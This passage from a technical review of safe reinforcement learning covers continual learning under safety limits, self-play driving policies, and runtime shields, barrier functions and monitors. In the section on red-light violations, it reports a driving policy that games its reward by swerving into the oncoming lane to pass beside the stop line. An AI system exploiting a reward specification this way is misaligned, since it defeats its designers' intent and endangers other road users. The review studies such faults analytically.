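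EWC also measures how much a weight affects actions, not how much harm those actions could do. Suppose one weight makes the delivery robot keep clear of a fire exit and affects its actions in only one state out of a thousand. If the derivative is 3 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the weight's importance is 0.009. A steering weight with a derivative of 0.3 everywhere has an importance of 0.09, so EWC protects the steering weight ten times as strongly.

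### Robots that lose and regain their legs

Coursey and colleagues tested whether a system can keep its skills and stay within its safety limits while it continues to learn. Two of their three tests use simulated robots that lose and regain legs. The HalfCheetah has one front leg and one back leg. It trains intact for a million steps, loses its back leg for the next million, gets it back, then loses its front leg, and so on for eight phases. The Ant has four legs and loses two at a time. Both robots earn a reward for running forwards and incur a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit, which stays the same in every phase and is about 3.2 metres per second for the HalfCheetah.

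In the third test, a robot arm turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying flat adds 90 per step until the arm rights it or the run ends.

The total cost is the sum of the costs during training, divided by the number of visits to each task. Normalised forgetting is the drop in the robot's reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, divided by the reward it had gained through learning. If a robot's reward rose from 0 to 2,000 and was 1,516 at the start of the next visit, its normalised forgetting would be 0.242.

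The comparison includes plain PPO, PPO with EWC, and three constrained methods: constrained policy optimisation and PPO-Lagrangian, both described earlier, and a version of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts its penalty with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule. Experience replay mixes old experience into each update. Coursey and colleagues also propose two methods. Safe EWC combines EWC with a penalty that subtracts 5 from the reward for each unit of cost. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged but gives less protection to weights that mattered on costly steps, so that unsafe behaviour is easier to unlearn.

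The table gives the HalfCheetah results, averaged over five random seeds and all tasks.

| Method | Final reward | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 ± 1,182 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 |
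| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |

Safe EWC had the lowest average cost and forgot little, but it earned about a fifth less reward than PPO. Its cost advantage over constrained policy optimisation is well within the spread of the results. Experience replay also looks safe and forgot even less, but only because the robot never learned to run fast enough to break the speed limit.

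Safe EWC's results may not be due to EWC. Adding only EWC to PPO left forgetting at 0.242, and the study has no run of PPO with only the cost penalty. The penalty alone might account for most of the improvement, since a step just over the speed limit brings a reward of about 3.2 and a penalty of 5.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, but this failed. The results match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, which suggests that the cost term had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss does not change the gradient. Coursey and colleagues suggest instead that the term was too weak.

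### Does a safety limit make a robot forget?

Coursey and colleagues conclude that keeping to safety limits and remembering old skills are fundamentally in tension, but the normalised forgetting results across all three tests are less clear.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.242 | 0.022 | 0.440 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.242 | 0.008 | 0.366 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.284 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
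| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 0.242 | 0.013 | −0.618 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.588 | 0.303 | 0.560 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 0.051 | 0.070 |

Only constrained policy optimisation forgot more than plain PPO in every test. On the Ant, PPO-Lagrangian forgot almost nothing while keeping its total cost to about 1,010, compared with 9,181 for PPO. This suggests that safety limits do not generally cause forgetting, since PPO-Lagrangian did not forget more than PPO there.

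The difference may come from the underlying algorithm. Constrained policy optimisation builds on trust region policy optimisation, while the other methods build on PPO. Coursey and colleagues observe that constrained policy optimisation learned the Ant task faster, so its performance had further to fall when the body changed. They did not run trust region policy optimisation without a safety limit, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the limit and how much from the algorithm.

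The Ant results are not strong evidence against a tension either. Most methods approached their best performance only near the end of the sequence, and a robot that is still improving may gain more from each new phase than it forgets.

The arm results mostly reflect failure to learn. PPO completed 89% of its tasks, PPO-Lagrangian 12%, and the version with PID 1%, so the last two had little to forget. Safe EWC completed 14%. Its penalty for a mug lying flat is 450 per step, which may have taught the arm to stay away from the mug and therefore from its goal. The costs also vary widely. PPO's averaged 112,210 with a standard deviation of 245,724, and some of that spread comes from differences between the three tasks.

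The study gives better evidence that a change of conditions can itself cause violations. On the robots with missing legs, violations rose at the start of a new phase with every method, although the speed limit had not changed. When the arm switched from the tap task to the button task, constrained policy optimisation tipped the mug more often, and it did so again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided these spikes, but it also rarely pushed the button.

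The limits in these experiments apply only on average. EWC also relies on the changes being announced, because it saves the weights at the end of each task. When a wheel wears gradually, there is no obvious moment to save them.

### The tested policy and the running policy

An update made for new conditions can also undo safe behaviour that engineers have already tested. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, measured this on Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained a policy on one arrangement of holes, trained it further on another, and then tested it on the first again. The policy had been completely safe on the first arrangement before the further training. Afterwards, only 10% of its runs there were safe if the further training used ordinary PPO, compared with 60% if it used EWC.

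With EWC, the updated policy still chose safely in 94% of the positions next to a hole. But the policy passes through the same few positions on every run, and one bad choice on that route is enough to make it fall. Scoring each position separately would have hidden this risk, because the policy would have looked almost as safe as before.

SafeAdapt replaces EWC's penalty with a strict limit on each weight. Engineers list the actions that could lead to harm in the old task. The algorithm then calculates the range within which each weight can move before the network might choose one of those actions. After every training step, it moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest edge. With these limits, all runs on the old arrangement stayed safe, and the policy still solved the new one every time.

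The guarantee covers only the old task. For the delivery robot, it could ensure that learning about heavy parcels never made the robot unsafe on an ordinary wet day, but it would not limit falls while the robot carried them. The guarantee also requires a complete list of the states in which some action is unsafe, which is easy to make for a grid but impossible for camera images. Anisimov and colleagues add that the permitted ranges might contain no policy that does the new task well. An updated policy may therefore need approval again, even if it is provably safe on the old task.

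### Can the system learn fast enough?

A robot that needs 20 attempts to learn about a change will always be out of date if conditions change every ten runs. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns this comparison into a safety condition. One network summarises current conditions as a list of numbers, and another forecasts that list a few steps ahead. The distance A between the two lists measures how much the system will have to adapt. Its capacity C comes from training records and represents the size of change after which it has usually returned to safe behaviour in time. If

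ρ = A / C

exceeds 1, the system accepts less risk until the change has passed. The permitted risk is τ₀ − k(ρ − 1), where τ₀ is the normal limit and k sets how sharply it falls. If C is 2 and the forecast change is 3, then ρ is 1.5, and with τ₀ = 0.10 and k = 0.1 the limit drops to 0.05.

This gives the system a reason to act cautiously before anything goes wrong. But C describes past learning, and a network that has lost plasticity may recover more slowly than it did before. Tomashevskiy accepts that C is a practical threshold, not a full measure of the network's ability to learn.

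The main experiment does not test recovery from a single change, because traffic conditions switched with a probability of one half at every step while a simulated car merged onto a motorway. In the 1,000 steps after a switch, violations occurred on 6.9% of steps without the method and 4.4% with it. But that window contains about 500 further switches, so it does not separate early behaviour after a change from later behaviour. Without the method, the violation rate in the later window was almost the same, at 7.0%. The paper also does not fully report how well the car did its task.

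*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents a related method, LILAC+, which combines this condition with two others. It adjusts limits, such as the minimum gap between cars, to current and forecast traffic, and spreads the permitted cost over the rest of the run. If 10 units remain for 100 steps, each step may use 0.1, or less if the forecast is risky. The table gives the results for the same merging task over ten random seeds.

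| Limits | Steps with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits account for 98% of the reduction in violations. LILAC+ removed about two-thirds of the remaining violations and lost another 8% of the reward. It read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the test shows what adjustable limits can do when the system already has information about a change, whereas the robot with the heavy parcels failed because it lacked that information.

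In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), a network does infer the conditions from the car's recent experience. The method forecasts how they will change and rejects manoeuvres that might leave too little room. With frequent changes, collision rates over three seeds were:

| Limits | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17.52% |
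| Fixed | 6.72% |
| Adjusted to current conditions | 2.74% |
| Adjusted to a forecast | 2.03% |
| Adjusted to a forecast, with a margin for its errors | 0.21% |

The forecast itself helped only a little. Most of the later improvement came from allowing for error in the forecast, which is also easier to copy in other systems. The paper reports similar benefits on three other road layouts, but its figures for the highway layout (11.76% without the method and 0.34% with it) equal the averages of its detailed merging results, so the rows may be mislabelled. All three papers come from one researcher and use one driving simulator, so forecasting seems worth testing but is not yet a proven safeguard.

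### A trial on a physical arm

Josifovski and colleagues tested continued learning on a real KUKA industrial arm. They first trained a policy in simulation to reach four targets, with noisy observations and widely varying joint behaviour. The policy then learned on the real arm, one target at a time, with EWC limiting how far it moved from what it had learned in simulation. Each target took 100 attempts of up to ten seconds each, at most 17 minutes of movement.

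When the safety cost was well above its limit, the algorithm only reduced the cost, and when it was well below, the algorithm only increased the reward. In between, it did both and removed the part of each update that worked against the other. The limit during this phase was a tenth of the one used in simulation, to discourage risky exploration.

Josifovski and colleagues report that, in experiments on the real arm and a realistic simulation of it, the policy adapted to the new system with little safety risk and without forgetting its general skills. Mistakes could do little harm because only two joints moved, at no more than 20 degrees per second, and an attempt ended as soon as either joint reached a preset angle. The delivery robot on the ramp has no equivalent safeguard, because stopping its motors does not stop a fall that has already begun.

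## What happens when cars trained by self-play meet other traffic?

A car in city traffic faces most of the difficulties described so far. It has to balance speed, comfort and traffic rules while sharing the road with drivers who have their own priorities. If it learned to drive in a simulator where copies of its policy drove all the other cars, real traffic is a new environment for it, even if it knows the street map.

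### One network for every road user

Much recent work on self-play driving builds on Gigaflow, a simulator and training method from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a single policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, about 9,500 years of driving. Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors, and used PPO and no recordings of human drivers. The policy controls every moving road user, from pedestrians to lorries, with up to 150 in each of the 38,400 simulated worlds that run at once.

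Gigaflow draws each agent's reward weights at random at the start of a run so that the policy meets more than one kind of driver. Reaching a waypoint adds 1 to an agent's reward. A collision at v metres per second subtracts α + 0.1v, where α is a random number between 0 and 3. In a collision at 10 metres per second, an agent with α = 0 loses 1, which it can regain at the next waypoint, while an agent with α = 3 loses 4. Other random weights cover comfort, lane position, leaving the road and running red lights.

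The network receives its own agent's reward weights as inputs, as the humanoid's preference-conditioned policy did, but not other agents' weights. It has to cope with neighbours that may run a red light or, rarely, drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of agents also fail to see other vehicles at times, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. These faulty agents are included to make the others drive defensively, and the algorithm does not train on their experience.

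Most driving is uneventful, so most steps have an advantage close to zero and the policy learns little from them. Gigaflow keeps only steps whose advantage is at least 1% of a running estimate of the largest advantage, which removes about 80% of the data and makes training 2.3 times as fast. In shorter experiments, a policy trained without this filter also performed worse, failing to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

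### Three million kilometres among copies

In a long simulated test after training, the Gigaflow policy drove more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. But in the simulation, copies of the same policy drove all the other cars.

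The test was also easier than the training. All 50 cars in each world had their weights set for safe driving. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement, used regular traffic lights, and let the cars make 15 decisions a second instead of about three. They also made vehicles appear slightly larger to the cars than they were, which added a safety margin. The cars averaged about 20 kilometres an hour, covering three million kilometres in 17.5 years of driving, so this was slow city traffic.

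The result shows the copies had learned to coordinate with one another very reliably. The two companies' cars that collided at the merge could each have had a similar record with copies of themselves.

### Tests with other drivers

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy on three public benchmarks without further training. Two of them, nuPlan and Waymax, start from recordings of real traffic. Most of the moving cars in these two tests followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, although the paper describes the policy as driving among human drivers. The cars' starting positions came from the recordings, as did their paths in Waymax.

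In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers reviewed each one and blamed none of them on the policy:

- nine came from invalid starting positions or sensor noise
- four involved pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it
- two happened because another vehicle ran a light

In Waymax, the self-play policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers attributed 55.6% of them to IDM cars behaving in ways that made a collision unavoidable, and 41.7% to scenes that began with vehicles or pedestrians overlapping. They considered the remaining five avoidable and the policy's fault, though other problems contributed to those too.

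These are good results, and the researchers published videos so that others can check their judgements. But each Waymax scene lasts eight seconds, so the 44,097 scenes total only about 98 hours of driving. Five at-fault collisions in 98 hours is about one every 20 hours, compared with one incident every 17.5 years when the cars drive among copies of themselves. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Waymax scenes include merges and difficult turns. Even so, the benchmarks include far too little driving to confirm the 17.5-year figure.

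### A smaller version on a real city's map

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach at the University of Tartu in Estonia. They hope to run their policy on a real car in Tartu, so they trained it on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes, using the open-source simulator PufferDrive and a single graphics processor.

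They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One is a transformer, which relates all the objects around the car to one another. The other, called Deep Sets, summarises each kind of object separately and has a memory. The table compares them with Gigaflow. CARLA, the third benchmark, is a driving simulator. Its score starts from the share of the route completed and falls with each infraction.

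| | Gigaflow | Tartu transformer | Tartu Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving in training | 9,500 years | 57 years | 630 years |
| CARLA driving score | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| CARLA route completed | 97% | 84% | 56% |
| Waymax scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 2.20% | 4.32% |

The CARLA comparison overstates Gigaflow's advantage, because Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. On Waymax, which was new to all three policies, the gap is smaller but still large.

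The transformer scored low on CARLA mostly because it broke traffic rules. It also sometimes took the wrong turning when stopped vehicles blocked its way. Its collision rates with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's.

### Driving round the red light

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the transformer. They estimate that about 84% happened because training and CARLA define a violation differently. In training, the car incurs a penalty if it touches the stop line while the light is red. In CARLA, it also commits a violation if it has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes, which the policy had not been trained to avoid.

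In the other 16%, the car ran the red light without penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and passing beside the stop line, which in the simulator covers only the lane entering the junction. This is reward hacking, and it is more dangerous than an ordinary red-light violation because it also puts the car in front of oncoming traffic.

A larger penalty for crossing the line would not help, because the car never crosses it. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. They also point out that Gigaflow rarely ran red lights in CARLA, although its reward seems to have been very similar. Nobody has explained the difference.

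### Who gives way?

The Tartu reward contains nothing about giving way at stop lines, so the cars could learn to give way only as a way to avoid collisions. To see whether they had, Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which two cars approach a junction or roundabout and would collide if neither changed speed. One car is on the main road, and the other is behind a stop line on a side road. The transformer controls both.

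There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road wrongly gave way to the car on the side road. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the test, the cars went in a different order in only one of the 63 scenes. The cars had a convention that avoided collisions, but it barely depended on the stop lines that human drivers rely on.

A person on the main road would usually expect to go first. The 63 scenes do not show what the policy would do if that person kept going, but the CARLA tests give some evidence of how it behaves around unfamiliar vehicles. Of the 117 stop-sign violations that the researchers watched, 62% happened when the car did not need to wait for another vehicle. In 24%, the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. In other CARLA runs, the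 car pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both braked in time, but neither moved again. CARLA's cars do not back down in this situation, though a copy of the policy might have.

When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped in 14% of cases and passed behind the pedestrian in 71%. In the other 15%, it drove across in front without yielding. The training reward included no term for interactions with pedestrians.

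In training, 49% of collisions involved a vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although only about a fifth of vehicle pairs include one. If one driver was careless, the other's caution made little difference. Tests that give every car safe settings, like Gigaflow's long test, therefore leave out an important source of danger.

### Steering that only roughly obeys

One of the Tartu team's changes, varying how the cars handle during training, helped the policy cope with a new simulator. The training simulator multiplies each car's steering and acceleration commands by separate gains between 0.9 and 1.1, and the tyres' grip also varies. The policy can't observe the gains or the grip.

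Suppose a bend requires the wheels to turn by 10 degrees. If commands always took exact effect, the policy could learn to command 10 degrees and ignore the result. With a gain of 0.9, that command turns the wheels by only 9 degrees and the car drifts wide. To do well with every gain, the policy has to keep correcting the steering based on the car's position in the lane. The transformer has no memory, so it cannot estimate the gain from earlier steps, but it can still make this correction at each step.

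This habit was essential in CARLA, where steering and acceleration follow more complicated physics. Sisask and colleagues report that models trained without the hidden gains steered too much or too little there, and so made no meaningful progress. Domain randomisation prepared the policy for physics that the training simulator did not contain. But varying the steering could not teach it about stop signs, which depend on other people's expectations.

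### Half an hour of human driving

Recordings of people driving contain those expectations. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how many of these recordings self-play needs. Their deliberately simple reward gives 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They point out that a car could earn the full reward while driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

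They first train a network to imitate human drivers, using as little as 30 minutes of recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo's vehicles collected in American cities. They then freeze this *anchor* policy τ and train a new policy π by self-play, minimising

PPO loss + κ × average of Σ τ(a | o) log( τ(a | o) / π(a | o) )

The sum is over the possible actions a, the average is over the situations o that arise under the new policy, and κ is 0.075. The sum, called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero if the two policies' action probabilities match, and grows as those probabilities differ more.

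Suppose the anchor waits at a merge 80% of the time. The divergence is 0 if the new policy does the same, 0.19 if it waits half the time, and 3.19 if it waits only 1% of the time. The divergence keeps growing as the new policy's chance of waiting approaches zero, so the penalty is largest when the policy abandons something people usually do. If two conventions earn the same reward, even a small penalty can determine which one the cars adopt.

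The pull is also weak enough for the reward to correct the anchor's mistakes. Trained on 30 minutes of data, the anchor reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes with replayed traffic, compared with 97% for the final policy. The table compares the final policy with one trained by self-play alone, on about 10,000 scenes that neither had trained on.

| Result with replayed human traffic | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
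|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Other collisions | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal with no incident | 96.7% | 96.8% |

The human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the share of scenes without any incident hardly changed. Off-road events and collisions that were not the car's fault both more than doubled. The trade-off remained with more data. With 30 hours of recordings, 0.8% of scenes had an at-fault collision and 1.1% had an off-road event.

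Speed may be part of the explanation. The self-play policy finished its scenes in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the policy with human data. Slower cars cause fewer collisions, but replayed cars behind them are more likely to run into them.

The remaining at-fault collisions also seem to be milder. Cornelisse and colleagues report that, with human data, the largest change in the car's speed at impact fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second, and the share of at-fault collisions with a change above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The 23.3% figure needs checking, because the reported shares above 5 and 15 miles per hour imply an average change of at least 2.4 metres per second, and the paper gives 2.1.

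### What replayed traffic leaves out

In these tests, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the car arrives at a junction two seconds later than the original driver, a replayed vehicle may drive into it where a person would have braked. The at-fault measure removes some of these cases by counting only collisions in which the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it. Replay can also make a policy look safer than it is. If the car cuts in and a replayed vehicle misses it by a metre, the test records a success, although a person might have braked hard or swerved.

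A policy can also adapt to replayed traffic specifically. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies among replayed cars. These policies had at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, a lower rate than any of the self-play policies, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes when they drove among copies of themselves.

The human data helped less when the other traffic could react. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, 30 minutes of recorded human driving lowered at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% among replayed vehicles, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% among IDM cars, which react. With the IDM cars, the share of scenes completed without an incident barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.0%.

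In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested driving policies among several kinds of traffic and concluded that policies trained purely by self-play overfit to their training partners. The table gives scores out of 100 on a set of difficult scenes. PDM is a more elaborate rule-based planner than IDM, and SMART is a network that imitates recorded traffic.

| Planner | Among self-play cars | Among replayed traffic | Change |
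|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 38.8 | −35% |
| PDM | 29.1 | 20.6 | −29% |
| IDM | 20.5 | 12.1 | −41% |
| SMART | 33.3 | 37.7 | +13% |

The self-play policy did much worse in unfamiliar traffic, but so did the two rule-based planners, which had no training partners to overfit to. Much of the drop may therefore come from the replayed traffic being harder. SMART learned from recordings of the same kind, so its improvement is better evidence that familiarity matters. The self-play policy still had the highest score of the four in both columns.

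### Scale, rewards or human data?

More training improves skill. In one of Gigaflow's diagnostic scenes, an accident blocks all but one lane of a road. Cars from the left lane could not merge reliably after 10 billion steps of training, but every car got through after 100 billion. Training on more varied scenes also helps. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy by self-play alone on 10 starting scenes, it had at-fault collisions in 46.2% of the 200 hard scenes, compared with 4.9% when they used 50,000 starting scenes.

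The Tartu results suggest that a policy's safety can't be judged by its training kilometres alone. The Deep Sets network had 11 times as much experience as the transformer, yet it collided about twice as often in Waymax. More training also gives a policy no incentive to follow human conventions. In Cornelisse and colleagues' experiments, the policy without human data moved further from the anchor throughout training, even as its driving improved. Gigaflow's random drivers may reduce this problem by preventing the policy from relying on any single driving style.

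Self-play may matter less than the amount and variety of training. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic. Self-play had no consistent advantage, even with twice as many updates.

Better rewards can remove faults that engineers already know about, such as the gap beside the stop line. Some faults come from the discount factor. With the simple reward and γ = 0.99, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 steps 0.53. The faster drive is therefore the better choice even if it adds a 10% chance of a crash, which helps explain why the self-play policy rushed. Gigaflow's designers dealt with a similar problem by keeping red lights in training to ten seconds or less, so that waiting was always worthwhile. They report that the policy still waited at longer lights in the benchmarks.

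Other rules are hard to write as rewards. Sisask and colleagues could penalise driving past a waiting pedestrian, but they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way at a stop line. They suggest using human data for such cases. *SPACeR* (2025) also makes self-play more like human driving, using a large model trained on recorded traffic. It identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to real-world use.

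Half an hour of human driving data contains few emergencies and reflects the habits of one place. Cornelisse and colleagues tested on scenes from the same dataset as the recordings, so their results do not show whether American data would help in Tartu. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy by self-play on the new city's map, without recordings of the city's drivers. This could teach a car the road layout, but the car would need another source to learn local customs that the map does not show.

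The three remedies address different faults, so a developer would probably need all of them. Training at scale improves skill, rewards can enforce the rules that engineers can write down, and recordings help with unwritten conventions. Distelzweig and colleagues had some success with a fourth approach, in which PDM drives and the self-play policy takes over only when none of PDM's plans is acceptable. This raised the score among replayed traffic from 38.8 to 41.7.

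### From simulation to the road

All the driving in the Gigaflow, Tartu and human-data studies was simulated, and the policies received nearby vehicles' positions directly instead of working them out from camera images. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, tried to close that gap. They trained one policy by self-play with direct information about the traffic, then taught a second network to imitate it using simple rendered images, again with copies driving every car. Finally, they adapted the part of the network that processes images to real camera data.

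In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the resulting policy, which learned without human examples, scored 38.5 overall, compared with 35.7 for the same kind of network trained on human driving. But it completed only about half of its routes on average, and on the most difficult routes it scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the network trained on human driving.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that researchers must transfer self-play policies from simulation before making claims about them in the physical world. Sisask and colleagues have not yet reached their goal of driving in Tartu. They consider their collision and off-road rates too high for real traffic, and their policies have never encountered a vehicle hidden behind a wall. They want to add hidden vehicles and detection errors to training before the policy drives a real car.

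## What can block an unsafe action in operation?

Constraints applied in training make unsafe actions less likely but don't rule them out. A policy that drives well for years of simulated time can still pass in front of a pedestrian. Engineers can also add software outside the policy that checks each action before the machine carries it out. A simple example is the mask on Interstate 24, which removes illegal speed limits regardless of the network's output.

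### Checking each action against a model

A *shield* checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces those that could lead to harm. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, start from a model of the machine

x′ = f(x, u, w)

where x is the current state, u the action, w a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and x′ the next state. The designers list the safe states. An algorithm then removes every state from which no action is certain to keep the system on the list, and repeats this until it finds nothing more to remove. For example, a car 10 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time, so the algorithm removes that state too.

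In operation, the shield allows an action if the next state will be on the remaining list under any disturbance. If the system starts in one of those states and the model is correct, it stays safe indefinitely, whatever the policy proposes. The guarantee therefore still holds after the policy is retrained, which is useful for a system that keeps learning in service.

The shield does not need the network's weights, but its model has to be small. Corsi and colleagues divide the possible states into a grid. If each quantity is split into 100 intervals, a grid of position and speed has 10,000 cells, and a grid of six quantities has a trillion.

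### A car on a wet road

A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate b stops in a distance of v²/(2b). At 20 m/s, it needs 25 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s², and 50 metres on a wet road where it brakes at 4 m/s².

A shield also has to allow for the distance the car covers before the next check. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a condition of this kind for a train. It permits an acceleration a for the next T seconds if

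vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b ≤ D

where D is the distance to the point that the train must not pass. The first two terms give the distance covered before the next check, and the third gives the stopping distance from the new speed.

Suppose a car's shield checks this condition ten times a second and assumes a dry road. With an obstacle 30 metres ahead, holding 20 m/s requires 27 metres, 2 to cover the time until the next check and 25 to brake, so the shield allows it. It allows it again at 28 metres and orders full braking at 26. On a dry road the car stops a metre short of the obstacle. On a wet road it hits the obstacle at 13.9 m/s, or about 50 km/h. Even if it had braked fully from 30 metres, it would have hit the obstacle at 12.6 m/s.

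The proof behind the shield is still correct, but it applies only to a car that can brake at 8 m/s². The designers could prevent this crash by assuming 4 m/s² at all times, but the car would then have to start braking about 50 metres away even in dry weather.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h(x) measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The controller may take only actions that satisfy

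dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the permitted rate falls to zero as the margin does. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a margin that starts at zero or above never becomes negative. In practice, a filter usually picks the permitted action closest to the one that the policy proposed.

For the car, a natural choice is h = D − v²/2b, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The condition then becomes

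a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 30 metres on a dry road, the margin h is 5 metres. With α = 1 per second, the car must immediately brake at 6 m/s² or harder, whereas the shield let it continue to 26 metres. With α = 4, it could still hold its speed. The requirement is strictest when the margin reaches zero, where the car must brake at its full 8 m/s², so full braking always satisfies the condition.

The condition keeps the car able to stop in time if b is correct. On the wet road the true margin is 30 − 50 = −20, so the car is already outside the safe set. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) note that barrier functions typically require an explicit model or reliable bounds on the hidden quantities. The condition also assumes continuous control, so a computer that acts at intervals needs extra margin.

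### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers can also let the learned policy run as long as a simpler, verified *backup controller* can still take over. Feng and colleagues' train uses full braking as its backup. The learned policy can optimize for speed, energy efficiency and passenger comfort, but the train must always be able to stop before the end of its permitted track.

The safety proof must show that the train is safe now if it can stop in time, that every permitted action preserves this ability until the next check, and that at least one permitted action is always available. Engineers can verify all three with a computer proof assistant, without analysing the neural network.

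The guarantee assumes that the backup's equipment works and that the switch happens early enough. A drone's backup might be an emergency landing, which needs enough battery and a clear place to land. The delivery robot would have to switch to its backup before it entered the ramp.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs measures how much the current input differs from the training data. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which can trigger the backup controller. Engineers can set the threshold to limit false alarms in familiar conditions. If a robot makes 100 decisions a second and 1% of ordinary inputs exceed the threshold, the monitor raises an average of one false alarm a second. Raising the threshold until only one ordinary input in a million exceeds it reduces this to about one every three hours, but the monitor then misses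 more unfamiliar inputs.

Such a threshold does not guarantee that the monitor will detect any particular danger. It may raise an alarm over a harmless new poster on a wall but miss a drifting distance sensor on the delivery robot.

Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, took another approach and trained a monitor called SMARLA to predict safety violations from the agent's Q-values, without access to the agent's inputs. SMARLA can give an early warning, but it may miss new kinds of failure because it learned its warning signs from earlier runs.

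A monitor can also compare predicted motion with actual motion, as RoboAda does. This would reveal the wet road as soon as the car commanded a deceleration of 8 m/s² but achieved only 4 m/s². But by then the obstacle would be 26 metres away, and the car would need 50 metres to stop.

### Shields that adapt

Feng and colleagues' adaptive shield starts with cautious assumptions and relaxes them as it gathers measurements. In one version, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield calculates bounds on both constants and relies only on the braking rate that those bounds guarantee.

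A car with this kind of shield might start by relying on a deceleration of 4 m/s² and brake about 50 metres before an obstacle. If measurements later supported a lower bound of 7 m/s², it could wait until about 29 metres. Because the measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designers set a limit ε on the total probability of failure, such as one in a million, and every update that relies on noisy measurements uses up part of it. Feng and colleagues prove that if the environment fits the model, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

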